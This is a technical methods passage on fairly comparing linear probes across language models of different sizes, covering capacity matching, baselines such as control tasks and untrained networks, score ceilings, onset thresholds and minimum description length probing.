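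A recent attempt to match input size shows that parameter count can be a poor measure of probe capacity. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, which are answers that are false or that the context doesn't support. At each layer, they applied the model's output step to the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream, then recorded the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of each resulting next-token prediction. A model with $L$ layers therefore gives the probe $3L$ inputs, between 84 and 126 in the three models they tested.

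The residual-stream entropies alone give $L$ inputs, so a gain from adding the other two sets might come from having more inputs. Yang and colleagues tested this by repeating the residual-stream entropies three times. With a linear probe, the repetition changed AUROC by at most 0.0001 in each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The full set of entropies did better in all 12, with an average AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.814 for the residual stream alone.

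However, repeating a feature doesn't match capacity. If $x$ is the original input and the probe has weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the three copies, its output is

$$w_1^\top x + w_2^\top x + w_3^\top x = (w_1+w_2+w_3)^\top x ,$$

which a probe on one copy can produce too. The inputs still span only $L$ dimensions, so the number of separable labellings stays the same. The one change is in the penalty. Splitting a weight vector equally over three copies reduces its squared length to a third, so the same $\lambda$ is a third as strong. The near-identical scores are what one would expect whether or not capacity mattered.

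Repetition did raise a small neural network's AUROC in all 12 cases, by 0.002 to 0.028. It doesn't let the network represent any new functions either, but the copies change the network's initial weights and speed up learning in its first layer, so the gains probably come from easier training.

A stricter test in the same paper used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce all $3L$ entropies to $L$ inputs for the same kind of network. This version beat the repeated one in 11 of 12 cases, which is better evidence that the extra entropies carry new information. The exception was Llama-3-8B on the SQuAD2 questions, where it scored 0.809 and the repeated version 0.838. Capacity was unlikely to explain the linear result anyway, because each probe had about 8,000 training examples. By the formula above, the noise multiplier is only about 0.016 for 126 inputs and 0.005 for 42. Yang and colleagues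 acknowledge that their main comparison, against a detector with $L$ inputs, doesn't fully equalise input size.

### Giving every probe the same number of inputs

Each common way to limit a probe's inputs or weights depends on an assumption about where the property lies.

| Control | What it makes equal | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| PCA to $k$ components | Number of inputs | The property lies in high-variance directions |
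| Random projection to $k$ dimensions | Number of inputs | Activations vary along far fewer than $k$ directions |
| Random subset of $k$ coordinates | Number of inputs | The property is spread over many coordinates |
| Rank limit | Number of directions the probe can combine | The property has many classes |
| Sparse probe | Number of nonzero weights | The property lies in a few coordinates |

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used PCA to check whether their probes were learning concepts by themselves. They trained linear probes on about 8,300 examples to tell whether a short text involved ambition. They fitted the principal components on separate sentences that were not specifically about ambition, so the labelled examples could not influence the choice of components. The table gives accuracy at layer 15.

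| Model | Hidden width | 20 components | 40 components | 80 components | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4096 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2304 | 77% | 80% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 89% |

Llama leads Qwen by two points at full width, but Qwen leads by two with 20 or 80 components, possibly because the top 80 components hold a smaller share of the readable information in Llama, the wider model. The layers also differ in relative depth, at 47% in Llama and 63% in Qwen. At the final layer, Llama leads with 40 components or more, so these results don't show that Qwen, the smaller model, represents ambition better.

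In the same comparison, the full-width probe did worse than a smaller one at layer 1 of Qwen, scoring 69% with all 896 coordinates against 74% with 80 components. The full-width probe can represent any function the smaller one can, so it must have overfitted or not finished training.

PCA ranks directions by variance without using the labels, so it can discard the directions that encode the property. Suppose two classes lie three noise standard deviations apart along a direction with a total variance of 0.03, while 100 other directions each have a variance of at least 1. A good probe gets 93% on all coordinates but 50% after PCA to 100 components. A low score after PCA therefore means only that the property isn't in the top components. Reporting accuracy at several values of $k$, the number of components kept, shows how many are needed before the property becomes readable.

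Random projection multiplies each activation by a random $k \times d$ matrix, so it doesn't favour high-variance directions as PCA does. It can still reduce probe accuracy more for wider models. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, projection multiplies the separation between two classes, relative to the noise, by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For classes three standard deviations apart, projecting to 512 dimensions lowers the best possible accuracy from 93% to 86% at width 1024 and to 68% at width 5120. If all the variation in the activations, including the variation that encodes the property, lies in 100 directions, the same projection doesn't lower the best possible accuracy.

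With a random subset of coordinates, the result depends on how the model distributes the property across coordinates. If a single coordinate carries the property, a random subset of 512 has a 10% chance of including it in Pythia-12B but always includes it in Pythia-70M, where the whole vector has only 512 coordinates. Both random methods need at least a few dozen draws per model, and the spread across draws is worth reporting along with the average.

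### Limiting rank and the number of nonzero weights

A rank limit restricts how many independent combinations of coordinates a probe with several output classes can use. The probe's weight matrix is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, so every prediction passes through $r$ intermediate values. The limit has no effect on a yes-or-no probe, whose single row of weights already has rank one. It also doesn't equalise capacity across widths, because the $r$ directions can still lie anywhere in the full space. For example, with 17 part-of-speech tags and a rank of 5, a probe has 2,645 weights at width 512 and 25,685 at width 5120.

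A sparse probe gives nonzero weights to only $k$ coordinates. The wider model still has more coordinates to choose from, but this advantage grows slowly with width. Specifying which 16 coordinates a probe uses takes about 99 bits at width 512 and 153 bits at width 5120, so a tenfold increase in width adds only about 50% more bits. If the researcher uses labels to pick the coordinates, that choice is part of training and has to use only the training set.

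The main weakness of sparse probes is that their scores depend on how many coordinates a property is spread across. Rotating the activations can spread a property from one coordinate across thousands without making it harder for an ordinary linear probe to read. A sparse probe's score may therefore rise during training because the property has become concentrated in fewer coordinates, even if it has not become easier for an ordinary linear probe to read.

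### Comparing probes over a range of complexities

A researcher can test probes at many levels of capacity instead of choosing one. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained probes of different complexity on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the frontier in a single number.

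One measure of probe complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix. For a yes-or-no probe, this equals the Euclidean length of the weight vector, so it depends on activation size and hidden width much as an L2 penalty does.

Training accuracy on shuffled labels is a more useful measure across widths because it directly reflects how much a probe can memorise. (Selectivity instead uses accuracy on test examples.) In the least-squares example, the unpenalised probe on Pythia-70M fits 72% of random labels. One could raise the penalty on the 12B model's probe until it also fits 72%, then compare the two probes on the real task. This matches their ability to memorise, though the required penalty may be far from the best one for predicting the property.

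The results depend heavily on the task. With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, two simple representations, fastText and one-hot vectors that only identify the word, beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, since looking up words in the training data gave 86% accuracy in English. They then tested full dependency parsing, which involves finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. With complexity measured using shuffled labels, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. In Marathi, fastText still led slightly, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25.

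The hypervolume also depends on the range of complexity. Suppose model A's probe is 80% accurate at every norm from 1 upwards, while model B's is 60% accurate from 1 to 5 and 90% accurate above 5. A has the larger area if the range ends at a norm of 10 (7.2 to 6.9), but B has the larger area if it ends at 20 (15.9 to 15.2). The paper advises showing the curves along with the hypervolume, and a comparison across widths should also fix the range in advance.

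### Choosing the best probe for each model

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that each representation should get the probe that suits it best. To choose it, they use the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a probe assigns to the observed labels before training, averaged over all its possible weights:

$$p(y \mid H, P) = \int p(y \mid H, w)\,p(w \mid P)\,dw .$$

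Here $H$ is the set of activations, $y$ the labels and $P$ a specification of the probe, including a prior distribution over the probe's weights. An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. A probe that is too simple assigns the true labels a low probability, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other labellings.

Strengthening the penalty on a probe's weights can remove much of the loss of evidence caused by extra width. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and uncorrelated inputs, each weight lowers the log evidence by about $\tfrac12\log_2(1+s/\alpha)$ bits, where $s$ measures how precisely the data determine the weight and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty on it. For example, if a wide model has 4,608 useless coordinates and $s/\alpha = 3$, their weights lower the log evidence by 4,608 bits. By comparison, encoding 20,000 yes-or-no labels takes at most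 20,000 bits. Strengthening the penalty until $s/\alpha = 0.01$ reduces the loss to 33 bits. A single penalty would also suppress the useful weights, but a separate penalty for each weight avoids this.

Immer and colleagues allowed separate penalties in linear part-of-speech probes and found that, for each representation, the best probe shrank a group of weights almost to zero. They also found that BERT probes for German parts of speech overfitted when the penalty was weak. Both results suggest that a linear probe can need far less capacity than its nominal size implies.

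Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. The 300-dimensional fastText vectors did better than the 768-dimensional multilingual BERT representations on verb tense and on every Turkish word-level task. The best probe for word-level tasks was usually a small neural network.

*Pareto Probing* objects that the results of such methods depend on the prior, which can be chosen to favour particular probes. Immer and colleagues reduce this problem by searching over priors, but someone still has to decide which priors to include. The choice of probe family also changes what the comparison measures. If one model gets a neural network probe and another a linear one, the comparison no longer shows how easily the property can be read linearly from each model. A comparison of linear readability should use a linear probe for every model and vary only the penalty.

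### Changing the label budget

A researcher can also keep all the coordinates and scale the number of labelled examples with width. At four examples per coordinate, Pythia-70M needs 2,048 and Pythia-12B needs 20,480. The noise multiplier is then about one third in every model, and the unpenalised probe in the invented example gets about 83% at every width.

Using the same number of examples per dimension is fair only if the number of labels needed grows with width. If a property lies in the same number of high-variance directions in both models, a well-regularised probe needs about the same number of labels on each, and giving the 12B model ten times as many would favour it. Someone building a monitor with only 2,000 labels also needs to know how well a probe on each model performs with that many. Equal examples per dimension are therefore better as a check than as the main comparison.

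A learning curve, which shows the score at a series of label budgets, avoids having to choose one ratio. A reasonable series doubles from 250 to 16,000 labels. Every model should get the same examples at each budget, with $\lambda$ chosen again for each fit. The validation set has to be large enough to choose $\lambda$ reliably, and the test set should stay the same throughout.

Suppose the 70M model leads by five points at 500 labels, the two models tie at 4,000, and the 12B model leads by four points at 16,000. A researcher who used only 500 labels would conclude that the property gets harder to read with model size, and one who used only 16,000 would conclude the opposite. If the 12B model instead led at every label budget, the difference would be much harder to attribute to the number of labels. If probe scores are still rising at the largest budget, the models' order could change again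 with more labels.

For most studies of linear readability, the best main comparison uses the full width, tunes the penalty for each model and shows the whole learning curve. PCA and random projection to a common dimension are useful checks because they fail in different ways. If the larger model scores higher at full width but not after PCA, the property may lie in low-variance directions. If its advantage disappears only after random projection, the projection may have discarded part of a signal that the full-width probe could use.

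## Running the same baselines on every model

Even with well-matched probes, an accuracy of 85% means little without a baseline, which is the score the same procedure gets without information from the model. Each of the six common baselines tests a different explanation for a high score.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | What changes it between models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The classes are unequal in size | Labels or examples that depend on the model |
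| Bag of words | The words of a text give away its label | The same, and token limits |
| Embedding layer | Token vectors without context are enough | Training, width and tokenizer |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the probe are enough | Width, depth and random seed |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure produces scores above chance by itself | Number of layers to choose from |
| Control task | The probe memorises labels for words | Width, and how easily a probe can identify words |

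Every baseline should have the same texts, data splits, label budget and range of penalties as the real probe.

### Baselines that use only the text

The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common training label. If that label is "true" and 70% of the test statements are true, the baseline is 70% accurate, and a probe with 72% accuracy has learned very little. If the metric counts an answer as right when it is among the probe's top ten guesses, the baseline has to guess the ten most common labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports six cases, exposed by a control task, in which nonlinear probes for an object's colour scored above 0.82 on this metric by exploiting how common each label was.

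A bag-of-words baseline is usually a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in a text. If it gets 80% and the probe gets 82%, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond which words are present.

Neither baseline uses activations, so one run is enough if every model gets the same texts and labels, but often they don't. Carmichael's labels depend on each model's own losses, so both baselines would have to be rerun at every checkpoint. Keeping only single-token words gives each tokenizer a different set of words, and a token limit can cut the same text at different places. The bag-of-words score also rises with the number of labels, so a learning curve needs a bag-of-words score at every label budget.

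### The embedding layer and untrained networks

A bag-of-words classifier learns nothing about words missing from its training texts. A probe on a trained model's token embeddings can do better, because similar words tend to have similar embeddings. The probe classifies a passage using the average of all its token embeddings, so it ignores word order.

This baseline can be strong. Abdelwahab and colleagues studied seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on averaged embeddings detected ambition in short texts with 87% accuracy, even though the researchers had removed every text containing words such as "ambition" or "aspire". A last-token probe at the final layer reached 92%, so the transformer layers added only about five points.

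The embedding of the last token gave about 50%, because a single token without context carries almost no information about the passage. Against that baseline, the layers would have appeared to add 42 points. Averaging works less well on long texts. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences involved ambition, a running average of the activations stopped tracking the concept, while last-token activations still tracked it. The embeddings change during training and their width differs between models, so the embedding baseline has to be rerun for every checkpoint and model size.

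An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. For Pythia, this is the step-0 checkpoint. A probe can often do well on it because each word still gets its own vector and attention still mixes in its neighbours. This baseline can also rise with width. The cosine between two random word vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.014 at width 5120, so words overlap less in the wider network. The probe also has more weights to tell them apart. Each model size therefore needs its own untrained baseline, preferably from several random seeds.

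Some researchers randomise only part of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, but left the recurrent layers above them untrained. Comparing this network with ELMo measures the effect of training the upper layers, whereas a fully random baseline measures the effect of training the whole network. A linear probe for part of speech was 96.3% accurate on the partly untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. Zhang and Bowman had earlier found a similarly small gap, but the trained network did clearly better when they gave the probe fewer labels. The untrained baseline should therefore also be run at every point of the learning curve.

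Probe results need a bag-of-words baseline as well as an untrained-network baseline. At step 0 of OLMo-2 1B, before any training, Reblitz-Richardson's probe for morally loaded words averaged 0.586 over the layers, while a bag-of-words classifier got 0.86 on the same dataset. By step 36,000 the probe was at 0.960, which is 0.37 above the untrained network but only 0.10 above the bag-of-words classifier.

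### Shuffled labels

The shuffled-label baseline trains the probe on randomly permuted training labels and scores it on the true test labels. Its score should be at chance. A higher score points to an error in the procedure, such as choosing the best layer by test accuracy. The baseline can reveal that error only if it repeats every step, including the choice of layer. It can't reveal copies of the same text in the training and test sets, because the training copy's label is now random.

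When Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, or on activations from random input tokens, accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer of all seven models. They conclude that the probes are not learning the concepts by themselves, but shuffled labels can't establish this, because a probe with enough weights to memorise its whole training set would also score 50% on new texts. They acknowledge elsewhere that some of the accuracy may come from the probe.

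### Control tasks

Test accuracy can reveal memorisation only if the random labels follow a rule that carries over to the test set. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word type, meaning each distinct word, one random label and applied it to every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might be a verb throughout the corpus, for instance. They drew the labels from the 45 part-of-speech tags in proportion to how common each tag was. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and remembering its label, so the highest possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words occur in the training set, plus chance on the rest. Selectivity is then

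$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table shows the main results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The nonlinear probes have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
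| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the control labels, so its small advantage on the real task may well come from extra capacity. A smaller hidden layer makes the nonlinear probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Well-chosen weight penalties and smaller training sets could also help, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

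Selectivity can change even when accuracy on the real task barely moves. For the linear probe, it was 20.6 on the partly untrained network, 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Between the partly untrained network and the second layer, accuracy on real tags rose by 0.3 points and accuracy on control labels fell by 10.5. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second-layer probe must rely on something other than word identity. This is plausible, but a layer could also make individual nouns harder to tell apart while keeping nouns distinct from verbs, without using context. A rise in selectivity over training, such as the one Li and Subramani saw in Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, is ambiguous in the same way. A graph of selectivity should therefore also show the two accuracies it is calculated from.

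### Why selectivity can fall with width

Suppose a yes-or-no control task covers 2,000 equally common words, all of which occur in both the training and test sets. At the embedding layer, a word always has the same vector, so a probe that has memorised the word's label in training also gets it right in the test. By the least-squares approximation given earlier, an unpenalised probe's accuracy rises from 72% at width 512 to 100% at widths of 2048 and above.

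If the same kind of probe is 90% accurate on the real task at every width, its selectivity is 18 points in Pythia-70M, 11 in 160M, 5 in 410M and minus 10 in all the larger models. The property is equally readable in all of them, and only the probe's capacity to memorise has grown. In deeper layers a word's vector varies with context, so the effect should be weaker, but it goes in the same direction.

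If the control task uses the penalty $\lambda$ chosen for the real task, it measures how much that particular probe could have memorised. Tuning $\lambda$ separately usually selects a weaker penalty, and measures how much any linear probe could memorise from that layer. Either can be useful, but the rule for choosing $\lambda$ has to be the same for every model.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is trivial. A program with no trained weights can solve it by looking up each word's label in the training data and guessing the most common label for new words. If 5% of test tokens are new words and that guess is right for 15% of them, the program is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.85 \approx 96\%$ accurate. The task also gives each word a single label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. Finally, they see no reason to punish memorisation,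 because knowing a language partly means remembering facts about words.

They prefer to measure how much a representation adds to a simpler one. A control function $c$ reduces the representation $R$ to something like a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is

$$\mathcal G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

the drop in uncertainty about the property $T$ when the probe gets the full representation. With fastText as the simpler representation, multilingual BERT gained 0.55 bits on English dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words. This was 12% of the labels' total uncertainty and the largest share in eleven languages. In Turkish the gain was only 0.05 bits.

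*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, got 74.48% on a control task. This made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the probe should learn the random labels about equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, since the same linear probe got about 76% of control labels right on the partly untrained network and 65% on ELMo's second layer.

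These objections are stronger against choosing the probe with the highest selectivity than against reporting control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as context for accuracy, and accept that a less selective probe may be the better choice when a property isn't linearly readable. Knowing how much each probe can memorise also helps when comparing how easily properties can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score that, according to the paper, doesn't need the tuning that selectivity does.

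High selectivity is also easy to overinterpret. A probe for harmful requests that only reacts to words such as "bomb" would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but this probe's selectivity would not show that the representation encodes harmfulness. Detecting this kind of shortcut takes a bag-of-words baseline, because a control task only detects memorisation.

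The random labels can depend on a feature other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would let it recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gave every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the differences between positions but removed any other link between states and labels. Selectivity, measured as the difference in AUROC between the real task and the second control, was positive for all 50 probes in the main results and averaged 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For other data, the random labels might depend on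 sentence template or topic.

### Three ways to compare a score with its baseline

Once each model has a baseline, there are several ways to use it, and they can disagree about which model is better. Suppose that a small model and a large one give these accuracies:

| Measure | Small | Large | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| Untrained network | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
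| Gain over the untrained network | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Share of the remaining error removed | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |

The last row divides the gain by the error that the untrained network leaves. With $s$ as the trained score and $b$ as the baseline, it is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

The raw score is the right measure of how well a probe will work on each model, and it is higher for the large model. The gain is how many more test items the probe gets right because the network was trained, and it is larger for the small model. The share is the fraction of the possible improvement over the untrained network that training achieved. It is slightly higher for the large model because its untrained network left less room for improvement.

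The share becomes unstable when the baseline is near the ceiling. If the baseline is 0.95, an error of one point in the trained score moves the share by 20 points. Using the share also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If label errors limit accuracy to 0.90, the shares are $0.20/0.30 = 0.67$ and $0.16/0.20 = 0.80$, so the large model's lead grows from 3 points to 13.

The three measures can rank two models differently only if the models have different baselines. All checkpoints from one run share the same untrained network, so the measures always rank them in the same order. A comparison across sizes should report $s$ and $b$ for every model.

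### When the words give the label away

Reblitz-Richardson tracked four properties through the early training of OLMo-2 1B and recorded the first checkpoint where each probe's mean accuracy across all layers reached 0.70. The probe for morally loaded words is the main probe from the noise tests described earlier. In the compositional dataset, the moral status of an act depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, someone may lie to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The last two columns use the bag-of-words score as the baseline.

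| Property | Bag of words | First step at 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Gain | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Compositional morality | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Grammaticality | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The properties appeared in the order of their bag-of-words scores. Four properties would match that order by chance one time in 24, and the third and fourth places are uncertain because the compositional probe reached 0.70 anywhere between steps 4,000 and 7,000, depending on the data split. Still, the match has a simple explanation, since a probe can pass a fixed threshold of 0.70 as soon as it can tell a dataset's words apart if those words alone give 80% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the order can't separate how difficult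 a property is from how much the words help. Morally loaded words come first when the properties are ranked by onset but last when they are ranked by gain.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets. On several of them, a last-token probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored almost perfectly with 32 training labels. Such datasets are nearly useless for comparing model sizes, because almost every model will get close to the maximum score.

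### Minimal pairs and held-out constructions

One remedy is to build the dataset from minimal pairs, in which two examples have different labels and differ only in the part that decides the label. The probe then can't use length, topic or style to predict the label. Both examples in a pair should go into the same data split. Otherwise, a probe that has memorised one will tend to mislabel the other.

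Minimal pairs control for word cues only if the words that differ appear under both labels. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" form a minimal pair, but a probe can still label them correctly from the word "betrayed" alone. In their dataset of factual statements, Wu and Wei made each false answer the true answer for someone else. One pair says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false), and "Marine Corps" is the right answer for another person. The answer alone is therefore a much weaker cue, and the probe needs to combine it with the name.

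Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart that keeps as many of its words as possible. When a word kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, later pairs used it in the other kind. For policy violations, both examples in a pair contain the same content and differ only in the policy clause, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting harmful content.

Even so, some cues remained. Wu and Wei trained on some kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, and tested on others. A classifier that read a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another. Spelling revealed which of these statements were true, as in the true statement that the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi. Wu and Wei kept both kinds in the test set, so a good score on that set should be compared with this baseline.

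Another remedy is to hold out one type of construction. Reblitz-Richardson's compositional sentences come in four types, depending on whether the motive, target, consequence or roles decide the moral status. When a probe is trained on three types and tested on the fourth, almost none of the deciding words from training appear in the test. On the final OLMo-2 1B model, such probes averaged 0.848, nearly as high as their 0.858 on new pairs of familiar types, while a bag-of-words classifier fell to 0.598. The probe score was about 0.55 at step 0, reached 0.78 by step 5,000 and levelled off near 0.82 by step 9,000.

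This is much better evidence of a learned representation than the onset order, because the probe can't be relying on particular words, though it could still rely on their tone. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative words, and a trained model's embeddings probably place them closer to each other than to "protect", "safe" and "innocent". A probe on averaged token embeddings can use that similarity, unlike a bag-of-words classifier, so running it on the same held-out types at every checkpoint would show how much of the 0.848 depends on context.

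## Choosing a score that can be compared across models

A baseline shows how much of a probe's score factors other than training can explain. Even a well-controlled result can mislead if the score's scale is poorly suited to the comparison, because the same change in a model's activations can look large on one scale and negligible on another.

### Ceilings

In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the best linear probe has an accuracy of $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ and an AUROC of $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$. In the table, $\Delta$ increases in equal steps.

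| Separation | Accuracy | AUROC | Probe error (1 − AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.0023 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

If a probe's scores for two equally common classes are normally distributed with equal variance, moving the class means from 1 to 2 standard deviations apart adds 15 points of accuracy, and moving them from 4 to 5 adds less than 2. So even if the classes separated at a steady rate throughout training, a graph of accuracy would seem to level off, and a graph of AUROC would level off sooner.

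Wu and Wei therefore plot probe error on a logarithmic scale. In their data, the AUROC of seven Qwen2.5 models bends towards 1 as the models get larger, while the log of the error falls in a roughly straight line. The log scale has its own bias, because it stretches differences near the ceiling. In the table, the step from 1 to 2 divides the error by 3, and the step from 4 to 5 divides it by about 11. The log scale suits questions about mistakes, such as how many fewer a monitor would make on a larger model.

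Small error rates are also hard to measure. An accuracy of 99% on 1,000 test items means ten mistakes, and that count typically varies by about three by chance. Wrong test labels can also make improvements look smaller. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, a true error rate of 8% appears as 9.7% and one of 1% appears as 3.0%, so an eightfold improvement looks like a threefold one.

When probe accuracy is given as a multiple of chance, the maximum score depends on the number of classes. A perfect probe scores 6 times chance on a property with six equally common values but only 2 times chance on a yes-or-no property, so these multiples can't be compared between tasks. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses such multiples, reporting that probe accuracy ended at 2.33 times chance in OLMo-2-1B and 1.20 times chance in OLMo-2-7B.

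### Onset thresholds

Many studies date a property by the first checkpoint at which its score passes a threshold. If the score rises by $s$ points with each doubling of the training step, and a second model always scores $\delta$ points lower, the second model passes the threshold later by a factor of

$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} = 2^{\delta/s}.$$

Suppose the second model always scores 4 points below the first. Where the curve rises 10 points per doubling of training steps, the second model needs 1.3 times as many steps to reach the threshold. Where the curve rises 2 points per doubling, it needs 4 times as many, for example 32,000 steps instead of 8,000. In both cases the two models improve at the same pace, and the 4-point gap might come from the tokenizer or the number of labels.

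Probe scores often have flat stretches during training. *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeated the training of Pythia models with different random seeds, reports that probe scores for several linguistic tasks rose rapidly until about step 10,000, and that most were stable after that except in the smaller models. A threshold close to a model's final score can therefore put the onset almost anywhere in the last nine tenths of training, and a threshold one point above the final score gives no onset.

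Models can be compared by the training step at which each one gets halfway from its step-0 score to its plateau. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change this step. But the step can be the same for a model that gained 5 points and one that gained 40, so the plateau needs reporting too. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold instead should try several and check that the order of the models stays the same.

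### How the online code works

Description length doesn't require choosing a single threshold or number of labels. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed it for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The score is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the activations.

If both have the same trained probe, and the probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, an efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on that label. This is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, and sending its weights would cost bits as well. In the online code, he trains it himself:

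1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random seed, the training procedure and a series of block ends $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = D$.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice encodes the next block with that probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
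5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, with more training labels each time, until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Nobody actually sends anything. Researchers train the series of probes, score each on the block that follows its training labels, and add up the losses in bits. Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first contains a thousandth of the labels, and each later block roughly doubles the total sent so far.

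In an invented example with 10,000 yes-or-no labels and two models, a probe trained on either model with all the labels is 92% accurate on new examples.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe trained on | Model A, bits | Model B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | None | 10 | 10 |
| 11 to 1,250 | 10 to 625, in seven blocks | 690 | 1,240 |
| 1,251 to 2,500 | 1,250 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 2,501 to 5,000 | 2,500 | 950 | 1,650 |
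| 5,001 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,850 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 10,000 bits, so the compression is 2.5 for model A and 1.67 for model B. Of the 2,000 extra bits for model B, 1,850 come from the first half of the labels. A probe on model A does fairly well after a few hundred examples, while one on model B needs a few thousand to be much use, a difference that final accuracy does not show.

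### Evidence that description length adds something

Voita and Titov tested the score on ELMo with the control task described earlier, in which each word gets a random part-of-speech tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
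| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was nearly twice as long because the probe needs many examples to memorise them. When the researchers tried ten sizes and depths of probe at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code for the random tags was never shorter. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the probe's random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

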